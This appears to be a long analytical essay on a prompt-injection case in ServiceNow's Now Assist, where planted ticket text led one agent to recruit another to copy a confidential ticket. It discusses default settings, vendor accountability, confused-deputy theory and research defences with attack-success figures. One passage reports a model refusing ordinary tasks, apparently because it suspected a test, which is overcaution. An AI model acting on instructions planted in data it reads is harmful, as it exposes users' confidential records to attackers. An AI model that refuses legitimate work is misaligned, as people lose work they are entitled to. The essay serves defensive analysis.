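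The attack AppOmni describes needed all three discovery settings. If any one of them had been missing, the categorising agent would have had no other agent to pass the update to. There also had to be agents on the assistant to discover. Even then, the attack worked only if the model followed the planted text.

The wider kind of attack also works without discovery, as ServiceNow's internal salary test showed with a single agent. Turning off discovery would limit a planted ticket to the tools of whichever agent read it. This would have protected the customer in Costello's test, where the categorising agent apparently couldn't rewrite descriptions, but it would do much less for a customer whose agents each have many tools.

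If "untouched" means that nobody had put any agents on an assistant, an untouched installation was not exploitable, because the planted ticket had no agents to influence. That isn't very informative, though, since a customer who buys AI agents will presumably deploy some.

A fairer test is a customer who added the two ready-made agents to one assistant and left every other setting alone. The default model, team, discoverable status and identity would all have met the attack's requirements. If the record agent's update tool also came in autonomous mode, the customer was exposed as soon as an employee asked for help with a malicious ticket. If it came in supervised mode, someone had to switch it to autonomous mode first, or approve an unexpected change without reading it. Without knowing the tool's default mode in 2025, nobody can firmly claim that ServiceNow shipped an exploitable configuration.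 The evidence does support the narrower claim that ServiceNow's defaults connected the agents to one another and gave them the invoking user's access.

### The settings in the current release

The Brazil documentation does not specify whether most of these settings were defaults or choices. In September 2026 ServiceNow advised customers to consider supervised mode for agents that can perform sensitive or critical actions. A builder can choose the mode when creating a tool, but the documentation page does not list a default.

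ServiceNow doesn't appear to have published a Brazil page on whether agents on the same assistant still join a team automatically, whether deployment still makes an agent discoverable, or what the default value of `sn_nowassist_va.router_redirect_va_agentic` is. The Australia edition is the latest with anything on these points. Like the Zurich edition, it lists `ROUTER_DECISION` as the default for the router property and `false` as the default for the override property. It also still tells administrators to enable agents manually and ties discoverable status to the choice of assistant. Brazil has probably inherited these settings, but that is an assumption.

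Customers can check their own instances for these settings. The platform stores teams in `sn_aia_team`, their members in `sn_aia_team_member`, and each tool's execution mode in `sn_aia_agent_tool_m2m`. If the record agent is in the same team as an agent that reads tickets, and an update tool is set to "autopilot", the instance has the setup that Costello used.

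## AppOmni's case that the defaults were unsafe

AppOmni argues that ServiceNow's defaults exposed customers to an attack they had no reason to expect. When an administrator adds agents to an assistant so that staff can use them, AppOmni says, the platform also groups the agents into a team and makes them discoverable, which lets them use one another. The administrator never makes a separate decision about this and may not know that the team exists. Each new agent increases what an attacker can do with a planted ticket, whichever agent reads it.

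### Adding one agent to a team

Costello writes in AppOmni's report that the possible damage depends on the tools held by all the agents in the team. Suppose an IT department has nine agents on one assistant, and they can only read tickets and suggest next steps. Planted text could make them give bad advice, but not change a record or send anything out. The HR department then adds a tenth agent, which emails policy documents to staff without approval. If its email tool accepts any text and any address, a planted ticket read by one of the first nine agents could now lead the tenth to email the attacker.

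The nine agents haven't changed, so a security review from before the HR agent arrived would still describe their instructions and tools correctly. But its conclusion that they couldn't send data out would now be wrong. HR's own review might also find nothing, since its agent never reads tickets. A reviewer would have to look at all ten agents together, and know that agents on a shared assistant can recruit each other, to spot the problem.

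ServiceNow advises customers to build small agents with one task each, which would normally limit the damage if an attacker took control of one. Agent discovery removes much of that protection, and the defaults did so even for customers who had never asked for their agents to cooperate. This is the best part of AppOmni's case because it doesn't rely on anyone being careless.

### Why Costello found "expected behavior" alarming

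The Hacker News quoted Costello as saying that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Expected behavior can be more worrying than a bug because vendors fix bugs. When AppOmni found the separate impersonation flaw, ServiceNow patched most of the instances it hosts, which protected those customers even if they didn't understand the flaw.

ServiceNow did not consider agent discovery a bug that needed a patch. A customer could install every security update and still have the risky settings, which new customers would also get by default. Someone at each company therefore had to learn about the risk and act on it.

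Customers who know about a risky setting are better off than those with an unpatched bug, because they can change the setting the same day. Costello's alarm therefore depends on his further claim that the settings "are easy to overlook". AppOmni offers no survey or interviews to support this claim, but it is plausible because at least one edition of ServiceNow's setup instructions didn't mention that agents on the same assistant could call on one another.

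### Settings and defensive wording

Costello also argues that secure configuration is "just as important, and sometimes more effective" than protections written into an agent's prompt. For example, a builder could tell the categorising agent never to follow instructions in a ticket's description. But the model might follow them anyway, and an attacker whose first attempt failed could try different wording.

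If a setting keeps the record agent off the team, the Orchestrator can't select it, however the attacker words the planted ticket.

Costello's claim is a sound inference from how the platform works, especially since he qualifies it with "sometimes", but his test didn't compare the two kinds of protection. The filter that failed to stop the attack is different from defensive wording in an agent's instructions, and he doesn't report adding any such wording.

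Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, seems to agree with the general point. According to Cross, he presented the internal test in which an agent changed salaries as a lesson about the agent's permissions, not the model's intent. He also wants people to approve some high-stakes actions before they happen. Neither remark is about agent discovery, so Casey hasn't conceded that its defaults were wrong.

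### Software that is safe as delivered

A standard for safe defaults existed, though Costello doesn't cite one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners set it out in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (April 2023). They define software as secure by default if it resists common attacks "out of the box", with no extra charge or steps for the user. Customers can still choose riskier settings, but the product should make them "acutely aware" that they are doing so. The agencies compare secure defaults to the seatbelts in every new car.

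CISA and 17 partners expanded the guidance in October 2023 and stated that its principles also apply to makers of AI systems. The revised edition, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, notes that manufacturers often choose defaults that make features easy to use. These defaults give attackers more to target, including at customers who don't need the features.

The agencies also criticize hardening guides, which tell customers which settings to tighten after installing a product. Such guides can be hard to find, and some assume a lot of security experience. Millions of customers have to do work that the manufacturer could have done once. The April edition instead recommends "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing each setting in a product that starts with safe ones.

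For Now Assist, this could mean that a newly deployed agent answers users but not other agents. An administrator who wanted other agents to use the record agent would turn on discovery for it. The settings page would list the agents that could then use its tools, and warn that anyone able to file a ticket might influence those agents. Turning on discovery would take a few minutes, and the default would protect customers who had never heard of it.

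CISA now keeps its announcement of the October edition in an archive of material that may not reflect current policy. But the agency and its partners returned to the subject in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. It recommends that agents stop by default when uncertain and refer the matter to a person. It also tells developers to separate agents by function and put strict boundaries on handoffs between them. Now Assist's discovery feature does nearly the opposite, since an agent that gets stuck looks for another agent to continue the task. But the advice came more than five months after Costello's post, so it isn't evidence that ServiceNow ignored such advice in 2025.

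None of this guidance is binding, and the 2023 editions don't require every feature to be off by default. The agencies suggest that manufacturers consider how an attacker might misuse a feature before deciding whether to enable it by default. They also accept that features which connect systems can make a product much more valuable. ServiceNow could reply that cooperation between agents is a large part of what its customers are buying.

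It could also reply that the definition covers "prevalent" attacks and that nobody has reported a real attack through agent discovery, but I don't think that is persuasive.

 

Prompt injection in general was already well known by 2025, and ServiceNow supplied a filter against it.

A better reply is that ServiceNow could reasonably leave discovery on if tools that change records started in supervised mode, because one default can make up for another. The record agent's default mode in 2025 is unknown, which leaves a large gap in AppOmni's case. The guidance supports Costello's criticism of the discovery settings taken alone, but it can't establish that the whole configuration was unsafe.

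### How many customers were exposed

Costello told The Hacker News that organisations not closely examining their Now Assist configurations were "likely already at risk". This is his judgement; AppOmni published no survey of customers' settings. Its figure of 8,400 organisations covers all ServiceNow customers, with or without AI agents.

Whether a customer was likely to have the settings Costello needed depends heavily on how many customers let agents change records without approval. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of customers with Now Assist agents had put one that reads tickets on the same assistant as one that can update them. If 30% of those customers ran the update tool autonomously, 21% of all customers with Now Assist agents would have had the necessary settings. If 90% did, 63% would have. "Likely" would be accurate only in the second case, and no published data shows which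 case is closer to the truth.

An untouched installation had no agents to attack, although TechRadar wrote that the attack requires a platform "left in default setup", which could suggest that every customer who changed nothing was exposed.

Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident" in the last year*, reports ServiceNow's warning that more such incidents will come. The 88% figure covers security incidents involving AI agents in general, so it doesn't measure how many ServiceNow customers had a particular combination of settings.

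ServiceNow is in the best position to find out, since it hosts most of its customers' instances. The October 2023 guidance from CISA and its partners encourages manufacturers to study how customers deploy their products and to publish anonymised results. A count of assistants on which a ticket-reading agent shares a team with an autonomous update tool would largely settle the question. AppOmni could produce a smaller count from the customers it monitors, although companies that pay for security monitoring may have safer settings than most.

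### AgentGuard and AppOmni's interest

AppOmni launched a product called AgentGuard alongside Costello's findings. AppOmni says it blocks prompt injection and data leaks in Now Assist agents and quarantines malicious users. Related features list a customer's agents, show what each can access and check their settings against a security policy. Costello writes that he built AgentGuard, and he recommends it several times in the research post. The same page invites readers to request a sales demonstration or a free security assessment.

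AppOmni therefore gains if ServiceNow customers believe the danger is widespread and hard to manage alone. That is a good reason to discount the phrase "likely already at risk", which helps sales and has little evidence behind it. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the record agent copied the confidential ticket, which ServiceNow didn't dispute. AppOmni's researchers have also found other real problems in the product, including the impersonation flaw that CyberScoop reported.

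AppOmni's commercial interest may have affected its advice more than its findings. All of Costello's recommendations are for customers: supervise powerful tools, split agents into separate teams, leave the override property off and monitor what agents do. He doesn't ask ServiceNow to turn discovery off by default. He also blames "misconfigurations", which is an odd word for default settings that customers haven't changed.

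AppOmni sells configuration monitoring and would lose some business if vendors made every default safe. A more generous explanation for its focus on advice to customers is that ServiceNow had already told Costello the behaviour was intended, so advice that customers could use immediately was probably the most helpful thing to publish. CISA and its partners, who write that the industry needs "more secure products, not more security products", would still want the manufacturer to do more.

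### Assessments from outside AppOmni

AppOmni's product launch announcement quotes Ying Ting Neoh, an analyst at the consultancy Frost and Sullivan, who calls AgentGuard and its related features "vital" for companies using ServiceNow's AI. The endorsement adds no evidence about the defaults.

Adversa AI, another security company, agrees in *ServiceNow AI Agents Security Risks* that the default grouping creates "unintended collaboration pathways" between agents. It gives ServiceNow's configuration the worst possible score for exposure to attack, but that score reflects the impersonation flaw as well as agent discovery.

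Adversa AI is less critical of how ServiceNow handles autonomous action. It calls the default posture "safe" because customers can require approval for each tool and the property that overrides approval is off. It gives ServiceNow's defences 8 points out of 15, crediting supervised execution and role masking, but warns that customers have to configure some of these protections themselves. This assessment is more mixed than Costello's and probably fairer.

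Adversa AI also claims that the default configuration combines three dangerous conditions: agents read untrusted text, have access to private data and can send information out. It is doubtful that the third condition holds by default for every customer, since someone has to add an agent with an email tool to the assistant.

Adversa AI based its assessment of agent discovery on AppOmni's post, press coverage and ServiceNow's documentation, and reported no test of its own. The AI Agent Index looked for outside testing, audits or red-teaming (simulated attacks) of ServiceNow's agents and found none.

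## ServiceNow's case that the behaviour was intended

ServiceNow doesn't appear to have published any answer to Costello under its own name. Everything known about its position comes from other people, whose accounts differ.

Costello gives the only first-hand account of ServiceNow's response. In AppOmni's post, he writes that he contacted ServiceNow's security team and "confirmed these behaviors were intended". The team then updated its "on-platform documentation to provide clarity on the difference". He doesn't explain which difference he means. It could be between one setting and another, or between intended behaviour and a vulnerability.

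The Hacker News (2025) reported that the update described the potential risks of the settings more clearly. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that ServiceNow had confirmed "intentional design choices" and clarified the configuration options. These could be quite different updates, since an administrator might learn from a warning about risks that a stranger's ticket can redirect an agent, but learn from a note on options only what each switch does. Neither outlet quotes a ServiceNow spokesperson, and both may have relied on AppOmni.

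TechRadar added that ServiceNow "won't be making any changes" and credited this to The Hacker News, whose article contains no such statement. ServiceNow tightened some access settings in later releases.

### Looking for the changed documentation

Costello's phrase "on-platform" suggests help text inside the product, which only customers can see. He mentions the update in the past tense, so ServiceNow had made it by the time he published on 19 November 2025.

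The public documentation from around that time and later shows little sign of a warning. On 24 October 2025, ServiceNow told customers that agents ask the Orchestrator for help when they run into difficulty, but didn't mention that text written by someone else could cause an agent to do so. Its setup instructions from late November also omitted this.

The Zurich and Australia editions of ServiceNow's introduction to AI agents, both updated in June 2026, also lack this warning. The introduction says that without a workflow, agents "don't know when or what to work on". Costello's two agents shared no workflow but still worked together. An administrator relying on the introduction would reasonably assume that agents cooperate only in workflows somebody has built.

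The closest thing to a public warning is ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (April 2026). In it, the company acknowledges that agents need more than the platform's standard security measures because they act and make decisions on users' behalf. An AI-generated summary at the top lists prompt injection among the threats that Now Assist Guardian checks for. The page does not explain that one agent can recruit another. It is dated five months after Costello's post, so it is probably not the update he described.

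### Why ServiceNow wants agents to find help

ServiceNow has a good case that agent discovery is useful, because it saves customers from building a workflow for every combination of agents. ServiceNow's introduction gives the example of an employee who needs a new password. One agent identifies the request, a second verifies the account details, a third runs a security check, and a fourth resets the password and notifies the employee.

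ServiceNow plainly meant agents to recruit one another, as Costello found them doing, and put real engineering work into the feature. The company's October 2025 documentation describes a scheduling mode called Route, which runs tools in parallel to save time when one agent needs another's help.

The password reset is a weak example of why a model should choose the next agent, though. The security check must come before the reset every time, so it makes more sense to set that order in a workflow. Discovery is more useful for unusual requests that nobody has planned for, but those are also the cases where nobody has checked what the agents could do together.

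### The user's permissions and the log

ServiceNow can also argue that discovery doesn't give anyone new access, because by default an agent has only the invoking user's permissions. The company calls this user impersonation.

Administrators can also trace impersonation through logs that name individual agents. ServiceNow describes these logs as a record of "who approved the agentic action", so administrators know whom to ask if something goes wrong. Users of the Now Assist panel or Virtual Agent can see which agent carried out each transaction.

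The log works well against a dishonest employee. If a service desk worker told an agent to copy a colleague's medical details into another ticket, the log would identify that worker. In Costello's test, it would identify the administrator, who had only asked for routine work on a ticket. The attacker's name would appear on the planted ticket, as it would on any ticket the attacker filed. The log would show an investigator whose session copied the text, but not whether that person meant to.

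The word "approved" is also a problem because AppOmni says the attack works only when tools run autonomously, which means nobody approves the copying. ServiceNow doesn't explain what the log records in that case. If the log lists the administrator as the approver, the administrator might have to convince an investigator that they never saw the proposed change.

ServiceNow may be changing its view of agent identity. Amanda Grady, its general manager for AI platform products, said in an interview reported by SiliconANGLE (2026) that a "fully autonomous agent" needs "its own distinct identity" and its own permissions. She may have meant only agents that start work without a person. If she also meant agents that a person starts but doesn't supervise, Costello's setup broke that rule, and the default identity setting allowed it.

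### Leaving the choices to customers

ServiceNow writes that agents operate securely "within the boundaries you define", where "you" is the customer. This is reasonable up to a point, because customers have different needs. A hospital might want a person to approve every change to a record, while a company that uses agents only to sort complaints about printers might not need that. Costello accepts that customers could control the settings his attack relied on.

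ServiceNow has explained its reasoning most clearly for its Now Assist Guardian filter. In a customer FAQ, ServiceNow employee Ashley Snyder says the filter's protections aren't on by default because the company wants to give customers "choice and flexibility". Snyder also warns that a filter built on language models can produce false positives, blocking harmless content. The FAQ encourages customers to test the protections with a small group first. By default, Guardian logs text it suspects of prompt injection but doesn't block it. ServiceNow's *Now Assist organization and tools* similarly describes an administrator adjusting the filter to suit the "organizational risk tolerance".

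False positives disrupt legitimate work. Suppose a service desk's agents handle 2,000 tickets a day and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them. With blocking on, twenty legitimate requests would fail every day to protect against an attack that might never come, and the staff would soon want the filter turned off.

Flexibility is a reason to offer the setting, but not to turn discovery on by default, because customers would have the same choice if it were off until an administrator turned it on. ServiceNow would need a separate argument for having it on, and the best one is convenience, since customers who buy agents expect them to work together.

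Customers also had less flexibility than the argument suggests. Snyder says the prompt injection setting applies to the whole platform and can't be changed for individual skills. A customer therefore couldn't use it to block suspicious text in tickets from the public while only logging it elsewhere.

Some of the other boundaries are recent. ServiceNow's Zurich release notes list access rules for who can discover and trigger an agent under Patch 1, and role masking under Patch 4. Customers could not add or remove tools on built-in agents until Patch 10, so anyone who wanted the ready-made record agent without its update tool probably had to copy the agent and edit the copy. Costello discovered the behaviour "earlier this year" (2025), when customers may not have had all these controls.

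### What "intended" can cover

ServiceNow intended agents to recruit one another and to act with the invoking user's permissions, but it surely didn't intend this to let an employee direct an administrator's agents by filing a ticket.

ServiceNow's own blog post *AI security at ServiceNow* describes prompt injection as bad actors manipulating an agent's inputs "to trigger unintended actions". By that description, copying the confidential ticket was unintended, even though ServiceNow had designed every feature that made it possible.

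Costello doesn't reproduce his exchange with the security team, so we can't tell which of these the team meant. If it meant that the features worked as designed, it was right, and Costello agrees. If it meant that the result was acceptable, that is hard to reconcile with the blog post, in which ServiceNow says it limits agents' data access "to what's essential" and recommends containing the damage from a compromised agent. The post is marketing and may not reflect what the security team thought. Still, ServiceNow can hardly argue that it didn't have to design for prompt injection.

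Outsiders had little information to judge ServiceNow's protections. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue hosted by MIT, records what developers disclose about their agents. Its ServiceNow entry says customers can control who invokes an agent and what data it can reach, but calls it "unclear what guardrails are implemented in the background". The Index found no account of which risks ServiceNow had evaluated, no results from internal safety tests and no description of sandboxing, which means isolating an agent to limit the harm it can do. It did find a white paper on responsible AI and a programme for reporting vulnerabilities.

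ServiceNow may have done such work despite the Index's "None found" entry. The Index may also have missed something, since Snyder says the company's model cards (published summaries of how its models perform) include Guardian's accuracy and false positive rate. Those figures would help a customer judge the filter, but they wouldn't show how a group of agents behaves once a malicious ticket gets past it.

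### The salary test

ServiceNow had tested its agents internally. The clearest example is the test Pat Casey described, in which an HR agent changed salaries. Cross adds that the testers found the weakness by deliberately attempting prompt injection. The original interview in Analytics India Magazine doesn't appear to be available online, so Casey's account is second-hand. It also isn't always clear which advice is Casey's and which is Cross's.

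The test supports ServiceNow's emphasis on permissions, because no wording could have made the agent change a salary if it had been unable to write to the compensation database. Cross's article recommends listing the data and tools each agent can reach and the effects it can trigger, and putting the strictest controls on agents that can alter financial or personnel records. Casey also wants companies to test and formally approve changes to an agent's configuration, as they would for other important software.

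This advice is harder to apply to Costello's agents. The record agent's job is to update records, so its update tool wasn't an obvious mistake like the HR agent's access to salaries. The categorising agent would look fairly harmless in such a list unless the list also included which other agents it could recruit.

The test also weakens the argument that customers can be left to set the right boundaries. ServiceNow knows its product better than any customer, yet an agent in its own test had a dangerous function it didn't need. The company attacked the agent and learned that it would misuse the function. Many customers have nobody who does that kind of testing.

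Cross doesn't explain whose permissions the HR agent used. Ordinary employees can't edit salaries, so either the testers were signed in as someone who could, or the agent had access that they lacked. User impersonation should prevent the second case.

It is also unclear whether the security team already knew about the salary problem when it told Costello that the behaviour he had found was intended. Both events happened in 2025, but Cross gives no month for the test.

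## The case that the fault lies in whose authority the agent uses

Some security researchers would say the root cause of Costello's attack was that the agents used an administrator's authority to do what a ticket's author wanted, even though safer defaults or a more careful customer might have stopped it.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

The problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it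 as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler write there, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler had permission, which Tymshare had granted so it could keep statistics. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with "authority stemming from two sources" and had no way to keep them apart.

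Banning writes to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a token for the output file, and he had no token for the billing records.

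In Costello's test, the agents correspond to Hardy's compiler, the ticket's author to the customer, and the planted text to the file name. The administrator supplied the authority, as Tymshare did. But the administrator also started the task, not the ticket's author, whereas in Hardy's example the customer ran the compiler.

That difference rules out the comparison under a narrow definition of a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) counts an attack as a confused deputy only if the user who started the task lacks permission for a resource and the agent has it. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the HR database. Costello's administrator could already read the confidential ticket. By default, ServiceNow runs an agent as the logged-in user who invoked it, which prevents the salary case but not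 Costello's.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre defines a confused deputy more broadly, as a more privileged component that an attacker gets to make a request on the attacker's behalf. Costello's attack does fit that definition. David C argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so he wants fixed rules outside the model to limit what it can do. He was writing about prompt injection in general, not about ServiceNow.

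*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this could happen with several agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that text in an email prompted the payment.

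### The missing check

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* and *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describe checks on the user who invokes an agent and limits on the agent's permissions. None of these controls depends on who wrote the text that led to the action.

The missing rule could be that an agent may take an action only if the invoking user and everyone whose text influenced the choice of that action are each allowed to take it. David C credits a similar rule to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, who suggested that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing.

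The table applies this rule to Costello's test. AppOmni doesn't say whether a ticket's author could edit it after filing, so the table assumes they could, which favours the attacker.

| Action | Administrator may do it | Ticket's author may do it | Result under ServiceNow's check | Result if both need permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the planted ticket | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the confidential ticket | Yes | No | Allowed | Blocked |
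| Update the planted ticket | Yes | Yes (assumed) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Give someone the admin role | Yes | No | Allowed | Blocked |

Once an agent had read the planted ticket, it could take later actions only if both the ticket's author and the user running the agent had permission to take them. The copying would fail at the second row, because the ticket's author can't read INC0000001. Using the record agent wouldn't get around this, provided the platform passed the author's identity along with the request.

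A related approach is to control where information may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that labels data with who may read it and who may have written it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who could read both may read the result, and anyone who could have written either counts as a possible author.

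Costa and colleagues describe a policy that lets an agent send data somewhere only if everyone who can read that destination may already read the data. Costello's attacker could read the planted ticket but not the confidential one, so the policy would block the agent from copying the confidential ticket into the planted one, whatever prompted it. The policy wouldn't stop an agent from giving the attacker the admin role, since that discloses no data. A second policy covers such cases by requiring that consequential actions be based only on trusted text.

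Reducing the agent's permissions is a weaker remedy. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. The planted ticket was such a destination. If an agent's job requires it to read confidential tickets and update ordinary ones, a list of permitted actions can't block the theft without also blocking the job.

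### Ordinary work that the rule would block

The two-permission rule, applied strictly, would make the categorising agent useless. In ServiceNow's example of an ACL, only someone with the "itil" role can update an incident. Most employees who report a broken laptop don't have that role. If an employee's description led the agent to choose "hardware" as the category, the update would need both the employee's permission and the service desk worker's, so it would fail.

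Service desks exist so that people can ask for things they don't have permission to do themselves. An employee who needs access to a shared folder, for example, files a ticket because they can't grant it to themselves. An agent limited to that employee's permissions couldn't grant it either. It also couldn't follow up a remark such as "this is the same fault as my colleague's" if the employee couldn't open the colleague's ticket.

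A more practical version lets the ticket influence how an agent does what the user asked, but not add new tasks. If the administrator asks the agent to categorize a ticket, the employee's description may affect which category it chooses, but may not make it start reading other tickets. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this kind of property Instruction Integrity. It requires every action to trace back to an authenticated user's instruction, although the user can explicitly tell the agent to follow an outside document, such as a recipe. For Now Assist, "authenticated user" would have to mean the user who started the task, since Costello's attacker also had an account.

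FIDES shows how a system could allow the category through. A separate model with no tools reads the untrusted text and must answer in a fixed format. A choice from sixteen categories carries at most four bits of information, far too little to convey an instruction to copy a ticket. The planted text could still make the model choose the wrong category. Qu and colleagues treat that as a separate problem that this type of defence doesn't solve.

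Open-ended requests are harder. If an administrator asks an agent to "sort out this ticket", the agent has to read the ticket to find out what to do. Costa and colleagues give the similar example of asking an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. Agent discovery is also most useful for unplanned requests like these.

### Testing whether tracking works

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that recent defences increasingly track where information came from and whether it may influence sensitive actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. That text can fill in values or select among steps already in the program, but it can't add steps.

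*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protection survives when one agent calls another. In one experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the database text in its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request, so the attack worked even though all three agents used CaMeL.

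The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data from tools. The software running the agents rejects any call that puts tool data in the instruction input.

They then split an existing set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks among several specialised agents and a coordinator. For each model and setup, they ran 949 cases with planted instructions. They also ran 97 ordinary tasks to see how much useful work the protection prevented.

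| Model | Attacks that worked, no CaMeL | Attacks that worked, CaMeL on each agent | Attacks that worked, multi-CaMeL | Ordinary tasks done, no CaMeL | Ordinary tasks done, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
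| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |

This is good evidence that tracking can stop attacks that pass between agents, though the test used a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who tailored the planted text to the system might succeed more often, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as proof of immunity. Flash Lite's low rate probably reflects its limited overall ability.

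The results also show how much the choice of model matters. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, the year of Costello's test, followed planted instructions in more than a third of cases. If he attacked a similar model, his success is unsurprising.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, report that 31% of attacks through messages between agents succeeded in their six-agent system. Their workshop paper is weaker evidence because they used older models and reported the highest rate among three of them for each attack. They also give a combined success rate of 4.2% with all defences on, but the figures in their table average about 3.2%.

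### The cost of tracking

An obvious objection to tracking is that it prevents too much useful work. GPT-4.1 completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks without protection and 24.7% with multi-CaMeL, so a company would lose about two-thirds of the work its agents could otherwise complete. Most failures occurred because the agent committed to a plan before seeing the data. If a CaMeL agent discovers that it needs another step, it can't take that step unless its program already includes it, whereas an unprotected agent can.

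Performance fell less for stronger models. Claude Fable 5 often refused ordinary tasks that contained no planted instructions, perhaps because it recognised a security test. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its success rate fell only from 91.1% with no CaMeL to 84.4% with multi-CaMeL. In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 dropped from 87.5% to 79.5%. These losses are tolerable for some work, but a company using GPT-5.5 might see little reason to accept them, since none of the planted instructions had worked even without CaMeL.

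The design of the tracking also matters. The extra machinery in FIDES made it 6.3% less useful than a basic agent when security policies were off. With policies on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent because it kept untrusted text out of the main model's context, which left more actions available.

Tracking can also have gaps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that its guarantee holds only for what is tracked, and that developers often relax the tracking to keep a system usable. For example, CaMeL's software can mark a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it, a flaw that Multi-CaMeL inherits.

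ServiceNow already records who reported an incident, so it could easily attribute a new ticket's description to that person. But several people may later add to the ticket, and an agent may read a dozen records before it acts. If the platform counted every contributor as an influence on every later action, the agent would soon have permission to do very little.

Customers couldn't turn on a setting to track who had written the text an agent acted on. CaMeL and FIDES were research systems in 2025, and the controls ServiceNow documents for Now Assist don't include anything similar. AppOmni advised customers to change existing settings and monitor their agents, but didn't mention any way to do this kind of tracking.

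This makes the confused deputy more useful for explaining the attack than for blaming ServiceNow for lacking a cure. It also makes the defaults more important, because a vendor that can't reliably tell whose instructions an agent is following has more reason to limit which tools the agent can use without approval.

### What agent discovery adds

A single agent with both tools could have carried out Costello's attack, much as one HR agent changed salaries in ServiceNow's test. Discovery lets an attacker reach more tools, but with or without it, the agent acts with the authority of the user who invoked it.

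Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment to Costello's in *OMNI-LEAK*. They planted instructions in a public table of employee data and had a privileged user ask ordinary questions about it. One agent could query the database, including a private table that the attacker couldn't read, and another could send email. An attack counted as a success only if the private data reached the attacker's address. Across 3,000 runs for each of five models, every model except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the data at least once. GPT-4.1-mini leaked it about once every four to nine questions, depending on the database and the wording of the attack.

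The researchers also tested a lone database agent, using planted text that told it to copy the private data into the public table. This is very close to copying one ticket into another. The attack worked on several models, although usually less often. With a database of 20 employees, GPT-4.1 copied the data about once in 250 questions when it worked alone and once in 46 when a coordinating agent stood between it and the user. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from once in 30 alone to once in 41 with the coordinating agent. Adding two more agents to the email version had no consistent effect either.

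*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) concludes more firmly that coordinating several agents amplifies the risk and reverses some of the safety trends seen in single agents. Given both studies, it is reasonable to expect discovery to make some models easier to attack, but not to assume the same of all models.

Handovers between agents can also hide an attack. When every agent used Claude Sonnet 4, no attempt to email the data succeeded. When Naik and colleagues kept it as the coordinator but used GPT-4.1-mini for the other agents, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The smaller model had reworded the planted instruction, so the coordinator never received the suspicious original. Now Assist could have the same weakness, since ServiceNow warns that the language model may alter data as it passes between agents.

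Stopping Costello's attack may not have required tracking between agents, because the planted text first had to divert the categorising agent from its task. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the OMNI-LEAK setup with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none of five attack attempts worked. Tracking across the handover would have mattered more if the administrator had asked for the ticket's description to be sent to another agent, for example to email a summary to a manager. The email agent could then have received the planted text as part of its instructions, even if the first agent had done what the administrator asked.

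## Which safeguards would have stopped the attack

Four of ServiceNow's safeguards are relevant to Costello's ticket-copying attack, in which the categorising agent read the planted ticket and recruited the record agent to do the copying. They are the Now Assist Guardian filter, human approval, separate teams and role masking. ServiceNow doesn't offer customers a way to track who wrote the text an agent acts on.

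### Guardian in log mode and in block mode

Guardian checks the text that the platform sends to a language model and the text it receives back. In log mode, if Guardian flags possible prompt injection, it records the request and the conversation and lets the agent continue. In block mode, it also withholds the model's response and shows the user a standard error message.

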